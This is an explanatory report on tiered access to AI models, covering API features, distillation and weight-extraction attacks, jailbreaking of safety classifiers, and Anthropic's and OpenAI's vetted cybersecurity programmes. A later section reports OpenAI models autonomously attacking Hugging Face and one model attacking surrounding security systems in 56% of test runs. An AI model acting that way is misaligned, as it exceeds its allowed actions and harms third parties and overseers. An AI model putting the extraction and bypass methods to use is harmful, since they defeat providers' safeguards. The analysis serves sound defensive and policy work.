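# Tiered access to AI models as a way to limit copying and misuse

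## What is tiered access to an AI model, and what is it meant to prevent?

Tiered access is a way of releasing an AI model in which the developer gives some users more access than others and sets stricter conditions for greater access. A member of the public may only be able to type questions to the model. A company may be able to connect its own software to it, a vetted security team may use it with some restrictions relaxed, and a few researchers may be allowed to examine its inner workings. Developers do this partly for commercial reasons and partly to keep rivals from copying the model and criminals from using it.

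A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model continues text well. The weights are stored in files, and anyone with the files and enough hardware can run and change the model without the developer's help or knowledge. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google therefore keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, and customers reach those models through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on chosen examples that changes how a model behaves. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. Safeguards stop or flag harmful use. They include training the model to refuse certain requests, screening requests and answers with separate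 programs called classifiers, and monitoring accounts.

A model's refusals come from its weights, while classifiers and monitoring run on the provider's servers. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the server-side safeguards and train the refusals away. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who trained away the refusals of Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published, for under $200 of computing.

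### The levels of access

Between keeping a model wholly private and handing over its weights, a developer has several intermediate options.

| Level | What the user can do | What the provider can still see | Can the provider withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Read what the developer publishes about the model | Everything, since only its own staff use the model | There is nothing to withdraw |
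| Chat | Type requests into a website or app and read the answers | Every exchange and the account behind it | Yes, by closing the account |
| API, text only | Send requests from software, in large numbers, and build products on the answers | Every request and the paying account, though not always the person using a customer's product | Yes; the provider can also cap the number of requests |
| API with token probabilities | See how likely the model rated each possible next piece of text | The same | Yes, and the provider can switch off this feature alone |
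| Fine-tuning API | Train a private version of the model on chosen examples | The training examples and every later request to the private version | Yes, including the private version |
| Inspection on the provider's servers | Study or alter the model's internal computations without copying the weights | The analyses a researcher runs and the results that leave the server | Yes |
| Downloaded weights | Run, alter and pass on the model | Nothing after the download | No |

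A model gives much the same answers through an API as through a chat interface, but an API allows far more requests. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, single out automation as the difference, since a program can send thousands of requests overnight. Every commercial product built on a hosted model depends on this automation, and so does any attempt to copy the model from its answers.

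A model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Bucknall and Trager give the example of "computation", which might be split into "com", "put" and "ation". At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. An API that returns these probabilities along with the text shows how likely the alternatives were, so each request reveals more about the model than the text alone would.

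Researchers disagree about which level of access fine-tuning belongs to. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access (sending requests and reading outputs), grey-box access (some view of the internals, such as token probabilities) and white-box access (full access to the internals), and they count fine-tuning as white-box. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, classify it as grey-box. Both classifications are defensible because a customer who fine-tunes through an API changes the weights without seeing them.

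Providers can withdraw features they host, as OpenAI is doing with self-serve fine-tuning. On 7 May 2026 it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will not be able to start new training jobs. Models they have already trained will keep working until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

Inspection on the provider's servers is the least familiar level of access. Casper and colleagues call its fullest form "de facto white-box" access, in which a researcher can indirectly run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of auditing techniques, it allows every model-based method that full access allows, from attacks that exploit the model's internal computations to the study of individual components.

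According to Toh and Jain, a provider that hosts a model can monitor use, limit its rate, spot anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down after release. It can do none of this once someone has downloaded a copy of the weights. Restricting who may download them gives only limited protection. Hurel and colleagues recount that Meta distributed a model called LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights then turned up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

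Withdrawing access also has a limit at the hosted levels, because closing a customer's account blocks new requests but doesn't remove the answers the customer has already saved.

### The case for structured access

The hosted arrangements are generally called structured access, a term Shevlane introduced in *Structured Access* (2022). At the time, developers could either publish a model or withhold it. Publishing let anyone study the model and build on it, but the developer couldn't know who was using it or for what. Withholding the model avoided that problem but gave up the benefits of publication, and outside researchers couldn't look for faults. Shevlane wanted to keep most of those benefits without the developer losing control.

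His argument relies on the fact that a file of weights is both information, which people can inspect and copy, and a tool, which they can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, just as a keycard lets someone into certain rooms without giving them ownership of the building.

Shevlane argues that releasing only part of the information does not achieve the same thing, because there is "no sweet spot" at which a user knows enough for the good uses and too little for the bad ones. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its researchers worried about offensive outputs, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with the model unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Information is also hard to control because the developer cannot take it back and recipients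 can pass it on.

Structured access, as Shevlane defines it, requires two kinds of control used together. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. They can be built into the software or into the procedure for granting access, and the procedural kind makes tiers possible. To prevent a model from giving medical diagnoses, a developer could remove medical text from its training data, which would make the model worse for everyone, or could vet customers and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls by retraining the model or building their own version. Shevlane already counted training a new model on the old one's outputs as a form of reproduction, and suggested limiting it with quotas on requests.

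His main early example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered through an API from 2020. OpenAI considered some applications generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could watch for breaches and cut off offenders. Another example was Google's image-recognition service, which recognised only the faces of a set list of celebrities, and only for customers Google had approved. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, does not qualify, because OpenAI limited access only by publishing it in steps in 2019, smallest version first. The small versions were worse at everything, harmful or not, and nothing stopped users from modifying them.

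Shevlane's shorter companion piece, *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, ties the proposal to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that by the time a technology's effects become clear it is too late to reverse them. A hosted model is an exception, since the developer can narrow or end access when harm appears. The developer can also loosen restrictions. OpenAI's early rules discouraged customers from building open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but in November 2022 the company released one of its own, ChatGPT.

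That episode bears on the most obvious objection to structured access, that it gives a great deal of power to the companies that own the models. Shevlane had two replies. One was that open release spreads power less than people assume. It leaves each user free to use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it, and those who already have money, data or legal authority may gain most. An employee, for example, cannot use workplace surveillance software on the boss. This somewhat weakens the claim that openness equalises power. Shevlane's other reply was that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, so that the companies would not decide alone. This was a hope, and it has been slow to come true. Four years later, Toh and Jain still describe developers as sorting their own models under frameworks the developers publish themselves, a method Toh and Jain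 call fast but lacking independent verification.

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) of Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly published models, describes six levels of access: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable weights, and fully open, where the training data and other components are also public. More open access makes it easier for outsiders to audit and study a system, but harder for its developer to control the risks. Shevlane recommends one part of this range, while Solaiman covers all of it and gives more weight to the danger of concentrating power in a few rich firms. She also gives an example of an intermediate level of access failing. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

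The gradient describes what a developer makes available, which is not quite the same as what people can use. For example, large models need hardware that few individuals own. *Beyond Release*, a 2025 follow-up, mainly argues that access depends on resources, ease of use and usefulness as well as release.

### Three threats

Companies and governments give several reasons for restricting access, and the reasons call for different restrictions. Three threats account for most of them.

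Capability extraction means using the access a provider has granted to obtain a model's abilities, or parts of its weights, against the provider's terms. The most common method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers use this standard technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but it becomes extraction when an outsider does it without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, calls this adversarial distillation and includes the use of a model's reasoning as well as its answers.

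Direct misuse means getting the model itself to help with something harmful. Hurel and colleagues describe a criminal who used Anthropic's coding tool to help break into networks, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations.

Attack staging means using access to one model to prepare or test an attack on another AI system or some other target. The phrase comes from *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The American non-profit MITRE, which maintains the catalogue, defines the phrase more narrowly, to cover only preparations against a target AI model, such as training a stand-in for it and trying out attacks on that. MITRE warns that attackers can do some of this work offline, where defenders have little chance of interfering.

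Copying can be harder to recognize from a single request than other kinds of misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an approximate version of a prompt that its staff saw in copying campaigns. The prompt asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and deliver insights backed by complete and transparent reasoning. Any analyst might write that. It revealed copying only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. By contrast, a single request for help making a nerve agent is enough to justify a refusal.

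A safeguard that examines one exchange at a time can catch much direct misuse but almost no distillation. To detect distillation, the provider has to compare traffic across accounts and know whether seemingly separate accounts belong to the same customer. Attack staging can escape both kinds of check because the requests may be few and innocuous, and the harm happens on a system the provider cannot see. In Shevlane's scheme, use controls address misuse, and modification and reproduction controls address copying, but neither group was designed with attacks on a third party's system in mind.

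### What each feature gives away

The features that make a hosted model more useful also help attackers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that evaluators can use token probabilities to measure a model's abilities with less noise, and that outsiders can use them to work out the model's size and parts of its internal design. A reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer, lets an evaluator tell whether the model could not do a task or declined to. It is also good training material for a copy, and providers now mostly hide it. Fine-tuning adapts a model to a customer's work and can reveal dangerous abilities that ordinary testing misses, but it can also weaken the model's refusals.

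It would be natural to conclude that risk rises steadily from one level to the next. Hurel and colleagues, working with 39 experts for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, found something less regular when they rated each type of access against each type of risk:

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Bypass of its safeguards | Tampering with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
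| Sending requests and reading outputs | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High |

Plain requests, which every customer can make, already carry a high risk of safeguard bypass and a medium risk of theft through distillation. Read access to the weights matters most for theft, and write access matters most for tampering. The ratings are expert judgements that the three authors call indicative, and they concern outside evaluators of closed models, a group much smaller and better known to providers than paying customers. Google, which has a stake in how such access works, supported the project. Still, the pattern is plausible, and it suggests that providers should control each feature according to the threat it increases instead of treating "more access" as a single quantity.

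After matching features to threats, the provider still has to decide who should get them. A chemist and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question, and a start-up testing its product may send as many repetitive requests as someone using the model's answers to train a copy. When requests look alike, the provider has to rely on what it knows about the customer.

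## Who gets which tier today, and how well do the identity checks hold?

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to decide customer by customer how much their models would help. Both started with cybersecurity, where honest and malicious requests often look alike. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in a piece of code, which may come from a programmer who wants to fix them or an attacker who wants to exploit them.

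At first, Anthropic withheld an entire model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations, while OpenAI sold its main models to everyone and relaxed their safeguards for people who proved their identity. The two companies' designs have since become much more similar.

### Anthropic's restricted model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to release the model generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years.

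Project Glasswing gave defenders access to the model. It started with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries. Many of these organisations work in power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

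Anthropic chose the new members mainly by how much harm a flaw in their software could do. For most of them, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements before getting access to the model.

The following week Anthropic changed the design, releasing Claude Fable 5 to all its customers and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable's classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer. Mythos 5 answers the cybersecurity requests itself. Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of Fable sessions involved a switch to Opus, and admitted that it had set the classifiers cautiously enough to catch some harmless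 requests.

With this pairing, Fable's classifiers protect both the general tier and the restricted one. Someone who can jailbreak them (reliably trick them) gets much of what Mythos offers without showing ID, so even careful vetting for Mythos can't protect the model's abilities better than the classifiers do. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any request, and they found none in over 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, made progress towards one in a short first attempt. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them widely.

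Anthropic has since updated both models, most recently to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. It made a larger change on 6 October, when it opened a three-tier application scheme, described in *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). An earlier version had a single level of access and covered only the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. Every tier now includes Mythos, with looser safeguards at higher tiers, and Glasswing members have moved to the top tier. An independent bug hunter with a paid subscription and a passport can now apply to use a Mythos model, whereas in April only invited companies and a few software maintainers could use one.

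### OpenAI's restricted help

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began as a pilot in February. Individuals who verified their identity were refused less often on security work, and teams that needed more access could ask to join an invitation-only programme. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) notes in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that the individual check uses a photo of a government ID, which an outside company, Persona, processes.

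A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding its trusted-access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model fine-tuned to refuse less security work and to analyse compiled software without the source code. Only users in the highest tiers could get it, and at first only a limited set of vetted companies and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named some of the programme's members, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. These five are also among Glasswing's eleven partners, so the largest defenders belonged to both programmes. The main difference was that OpenAI was prepared to admit thousands of individuals.

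OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access in place by May. The general public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with looser safeguards for work such as analysing malware or checking that a patch works, though OpenAI still blocked credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber for penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a system with its owner's permission to see whether the defences hold. OpenAI said it intended this first version to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable.

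In August OpenAI reorganised its programme under the name Daybreak, with two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models without the separate cybersecurity filters that normally surround them. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured how often each version answered requests for advanced offensive techniques:

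| Model and access | Share of advanced requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, general public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the filters made almost no difference, because the model's own training still led it to refuse. So the boundary between Blue and Red is the one that matters for the most dangerous requests. OpenAI's own test consists of the requests that models refuse most, so it understates what Blue users gain in ordinary defensive work. It also counts answers without measuring their quality, and the permissive model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, isn't always better. It scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on another OpenAI test, of finding flaws and reporting them well.

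OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model to reach that level on the company's scale. The rating means that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. In December, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Both models broke into a simulated company network that had no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

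OpenAI released Astra broadly in September but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced security work, and planned to extend that access to Daybreak Blue later. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a newer specialised model, to Daybreak. OpenAI also created what amounts to a tier below the general one. Its *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the model refuses a wider range of requests that could serve good or bad ends when they come from accounts flagged as higher risk. OpenAI assigns people to this tier based on its own risk assessment, not on an application.

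### What an applicant has to show

Both companies now offer a ladder of access, and the checks become stricter towards the top.

| Tier | Who may apply | What the company checks | What the tier opens up | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID for individuals, business registration for organisations, login security | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a vulnerability is real | No default limit |
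| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | The same, plus proof of past testing work, staff background checks and control of devices | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Up to 75 per organisation |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | The same, plus authority to test such systems and a joint review with the US government | Testing of power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers | Up to 25 per organisation |
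| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity, account security, a legal declaration of authorised use | General models without the separate cybersecurity filters | No stated limit |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Individuals and organisations | The same, for work that includes advanced vulnerability research | Models trained for security work | No stated limit |

Anthropic's Red Team tier requires stronger proof. An established testing firm can offer a professional accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw to CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates, public information about its services, and either a sample of recent work or a client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though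 demand has lengthened the wait for Red Team Access.

Such evidence works well against people with false names and no track record, but much less well against a skilled tester who also commits crimes and holds the same certificates as an honest colleague. Another weakness is that Anthropic relies on organisations to declare that they have many of the required security controls, though it enforces some itself. In its console, for instance, a team's workspace stays inactive until it meets the login rules, and an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back under the limit.

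Security firms complicate identity checks because they work for clients the AI company has never vetted. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service. Usually the firm's own staff operate the model and the client sees only finished, reviewed results. Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let clients write their own requests. OpenAI lets companies such as IBM, Accenture and Cisco build its models into security products and services, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Both arrangements spread the benefit well beyond the vetted users, but the AI company has to rely on another firm to know its own clients. Reseller networks exploit the same gap with ordinary accounts.

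Outsiders can't calculate how often the identity checks let the wrong person in, because Anthropic's programme page and OpenAI's announcements don't include rejection rates or counts of members the companies later expelled.

### Biology and borders

Anthropic applies the same approach to biology, but access requires separate permission. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it went further because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and because the models had become better at real laboratory science. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a harmless virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. This skill is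 useful in gene therapy, but its other possible uses are worrying.

Broad blocking seriously hampers biologists, so Anthropic planned a programme that removes the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of life scientists but keeps the cybersecurity ones. It later adjusted Fable 5's biology safeguards for everyone, which it said substantially reduced false alarms. Approval for cybersecurity work does not loosen the biology safeguards. Keeping the permissions separate seems sensible, because a reviewer who wrongly approves a penetration tester does not also give that person a less restricted biology assistant.

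An applicant's location also matters, although the published criteria for the cybersecurity programme do not name banned countries. When it opened the three tiers, Anthropic said it would consider an applicant's legal environment, the risk of someone diverting the model's abilities, and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to provide access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. An identity check cannot rule out compulsion, because an honest company may be in a country whose government can order it to hand over its login. Honest defenders in such countries are therefore at a disadvantage that they cannot overcome by being better at their jobs.

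Export controls have also affected ordinary customers. After the June launch, a US government directive suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later restored access to both.

### The Mythos Preview incident

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group had been using Mythos Preview without permission since the day Anthropic announced it. The members belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord, where they gathered information about unreleased AI models. They gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is strong evidence that they had access.

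The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's account, reports that a person working for one of Anthropic's contractors appears to have helped, and that the group worked out where the model was hosted. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), also citing Bloomberg, adds that the group still had access and had not used the model for cyberattacks. The group said it acted out of curiosity. That may be true, but outsiders have little evidence beyond the group's own statement.

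Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that vendor. The news site VKTR noted that, as of late April, the company had not confirmed how the group got in, whether it had shut them out, or whether they had used the model's offensive abilities. Anthropic's announcements of the June expansion and the October tiers do not mention the incident.

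The failure was in controlling which people could reach the model through an outside firm that Anthropic already trusted, not in vetting partners, since no impostor got onto the Glasswing list. Monitoring seems to have failed too. If Bloomberg is right that the group used the model regularly for two weeks, Anthropic either did not notice or noticed and had not yet managed to stop them.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of employees across the partner companies probably had access. This is a fair criticism of short lists, because fifty organisations may have as many people as OpenAI's much broader programme. Lindner also asserted that China must already have got in, but he offered no evidence beyond the ease of this leak.

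Anthropic's October rules address this kind of weakness, whether or not the incident prompted them. In the two upper tiers, only members of a named team may use the model, on devices their organisation controls, and they must log in with credentials that a fake website cannot trick them into giving away. Anthropic's console also requires customers in those tiers to turn off API keys, the long passwords that let software connect, because a key works for anyone who has it.

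### Why admission is only half of the check

Suppose 10,000 people apply for a restricted tier and 100 of them are malicious. If identity checks reject 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones, 10 malicious users get in and 495 honest applicants are shut out.

Before the check, one applicant in 100 was malicious. Among the 9,415 people admitted, about one in 940 was. But the provider also turned away more than five honest people for every malicious one, because honest applicants are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces many mistakes.

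Identity checks may reduce harm much less than they reduce the number of malicious users. One competent attacker with a permissive model can be enough to shut down a hospital group, so if a check cuts 100 malicious users to ten, those ten may be almost as dangerous as the full 100. They are also likely to be the best prepared, since the check has removed the careless ones, and they now have a more helpful model than the public gets.

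The check's usefulness therefore depends on what the provider does after letting people in. Without monitoring, the ten can carry on until a victim complains. Monitoring that catches 80% of them before they do serious damage would leave two.

Good monitoring also lets a provider reject fewer honest applicants. A looser check that rejects 70% of malicious applicants and only 1% of honest ones would admit 30 malicious users and shut out 99 honest people instead of 495. If monitoring again catches 80% of the malicious users, six remain, which is fewer than the ten left by the strict check without monitoring. This comparison slightly overstates the looser check's advantage, because people who can deceive a reviewer may also be good at hiding their activity. But the identity check makes monitoring more effective, since a banned user needs a new identity to return, not just a new email address.

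Monitoring requires records, so Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including Fable, for 30 days. It says it won't use the data for training. By default, its cybersecurity programme also requires that people be able to review what automated systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock cloud service does not yet support such review, so most Bedrock customers cannot join. OpenAI warned in April that its permissive models might not be available to customers who want zero data retention, which means the provider keeps no record of requests. It added that it sees less of what users do when they come through another company's platform.

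Anthropic makes an exception for organisations that already have an exemption from data retention, letting them use the cybersecurity models internally without having their data retained. Anthropic may well know and trust these customers, and banks and hospitals have good reasons for not wanting their data stored. But the Mythos Preview intruders gained access through a trusted firm, and that kind of misuse is much harder to reconstruct without records.

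Monitoring also guards against a model going further than an honest user asked, which no identity check can detect. In July, OpenAI models under test planned and carried out an attack on Hugging Face by themselves (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI then built a test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Even a perfectly vetted defender running Sol, the older model, with reduced safeguards could have caused an incident without meaning to.

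### A short list or wide verified access?

The main argument for wide access is that almost every organisation has software to defend. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. A list of 200 leaves out nearly all of them, including the small firms and local hospitals with the fewest security staff. OpenAI therefore wants objective and increasingly automated criteria for access. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin said of cybersecurity that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers".

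An invitation list also gives the inviter power. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). A security company that gets a powerful model before its competitors has a commercial advantage, and companies left out have little chance to appeal. Published criteria reduce this problem but don't remove it, because Anthropic still reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees breaches of its policies.

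These models are expensive to run, so a volunteer who maintains widely used software may pass every check and still be unable to pay for access. OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded with free credits. OpenAI's Daybreak page offers defenders $1 billion worth, and ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports a $35 million Anthropic fund for open-source developers.

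Giving access to a short list of organisations can protect many others, because a few organisations maintain software that everyone else uses. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, a hospital outside Glasswing gets the fix with its next update. Anthropic says that the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within weeks, and that checking, reporting and fixing flaws is now slower than finding them. If so, admitting thousands more people to search for flaws would mostly add to the backlog, unless they also helped with the repairs.

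A short access list also gives developers time to build safeguards. On 2 June Anthropic said that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities, and that as far as it knew, no other developer did either. The following week it released Fable 5 with safeguards that it called robust enough. Such a quick change is some reason to doubt one of the two statements, but it also suggests that the delay served a purpose.

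That time is limited, though, as Anthropic expected in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Once attackers can get such a model elsewhere, keeping the restricted one from honest defenders protects nobody. Limiting access to a short list of users therefore makes most sense in the first months after a model gains a dangerous new ability, while its developer is still testing the safeguards and the most important software is unpatched. After that, wide access with close monitoring looks better.

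Both companies have ended up acting roughly this way. In April, OpenAI told Nextgov/FCW that it disagreed with those who would restrict advanced abilities to a very small group of partners (*OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*, 2026). Four months later, it gave a small group of testers first access to Astra's strongest security abilities. Anthropic instead widened access, opening Mythos to individual applicants six months after announcing that it was too dangerous to release. It still keeps a short list for Specialized Access, for which it and the US government jointly review every new applicant.

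## How much of a model can be copied through its API?

Identity checks and monitoring protect a hosted model only while people have to use it through the provider. A customer who builds a good enough copy no longer needs an account, and the provider cannot monitor the copy or switch it off. The protection a tier offers therefore depends partly on how much of the model customers can reproduce from its answers.

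Someone with API access could try to copy a model's weights, which would give them the model itself, or copy its behaviour by training another model to answer in the same way. Researchers have recovered only a small part of a commercial language model's weights through an API. Copying behaviour works much better, though the result depends on the copier's own model, the task, and how much of the original model's reasoning the copier can see or reconstruct.

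### Recovering weights

The earliest commercial models that researchers copied this way were tiny. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues studied services from Amazon, BigML and others that let a company train a model on data it uploaded and, in some cases, charge other people for each prediction. One common type of model was logistic regression, which multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With d features, the model has d + 1 unknowns, which are the weights and the constant. Each exact probability returned gives one linear equation in those unknowns, so d + 1 queries are normally enough to solve for all of them.

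In the 2016 paper "Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs", researchers trained models in their own Amazon and BigML accounts and then copied them through the APIs. Copying a digit-recognition model on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. A decision tree on BigML took 4,013 queries, the most of the four reported cases. The copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At BigML's prices of $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, copying the tree would have cost about $20 at most. When the API returned only the predicted category, without probabilities, copying took up to 100 times as many queries, but for several types of model the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of inputs.

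A large language model has billions of weights in many layers, and the steps between the layers are not linear, so nobody can write down such simple equations and solve them. The last layer is an exception, and Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used it in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) to obtain the first exact information about the weights of a deployed language model.

Before choosing a token, a model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The length of this list, h, is a basic measure of the model's size. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a table of weights, W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities:

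scores = W × hidden state

probability of token i = exp(score of i) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The vocabulary is much longer than the hidden state. The first LLaMA models, for example, have 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers. This difference exposes the layer. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five words and a hidden state of two numbers. Each answer comes with five scores, but all five depend on the same two numbers, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same two basic lists. Once an observer has two different answers, the scores for a third are just a mixture of the first two. An observer can therefore find h by counting how many answers it takes before new ones are only mixtures of earlier ones.

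The collected scores also reveal the contents of W, except that an outsider can't tell which of several equivalent versions the provider uses. Recombining the numbers in the hidden state and adjusting W to compensate would leave the model's probabilities unchanged.

In January 2024 OpenAI's API showed probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the chances of chosen tokens, and they could combine the two features to work out the other probabilities. With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layers of two small models, ada for $4 and babbage for $12, and found that their hidden states contained 1,024 and 2,048 numbers. They also found the hidden sizes of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these sizes but asked them not to publish them. They estimated that recovering the whole last layer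 would cost $2,000 for one version and $8,000 for the other, but did not attempt it.

OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The changes resembled those the team had proposed, such as refusing requests that use both features at once, since having both made the attack ten times cheaper. Such changes hurt some honest customers, who adjust the chances of tokens to keep a model's output in a required format. Carlini and colleagues also showed that extraction is still possible, at a higher cost, when the API returns no probabilities, as long as customers can freely adjust the chances of tokens.

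Even a complete last layer is only a small part of a working model. In the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, it contains 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is 2% of the total. In the 65-billion version, it is 0.4%. The team saw no obvious way to extract the layers behind it and no immediate practical consequence of having it, although knowing a model's size may help a competitor. Later theoretical work, such as *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024), deals with much simpler language models and lists only isolated components as having been copied from real ones.

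### What distillation minimises

Distillation does not require the teacher's weights. The student starts as a separate model, usually an open-weight one that already writes well, and training moves its answers closer to the teacher's.

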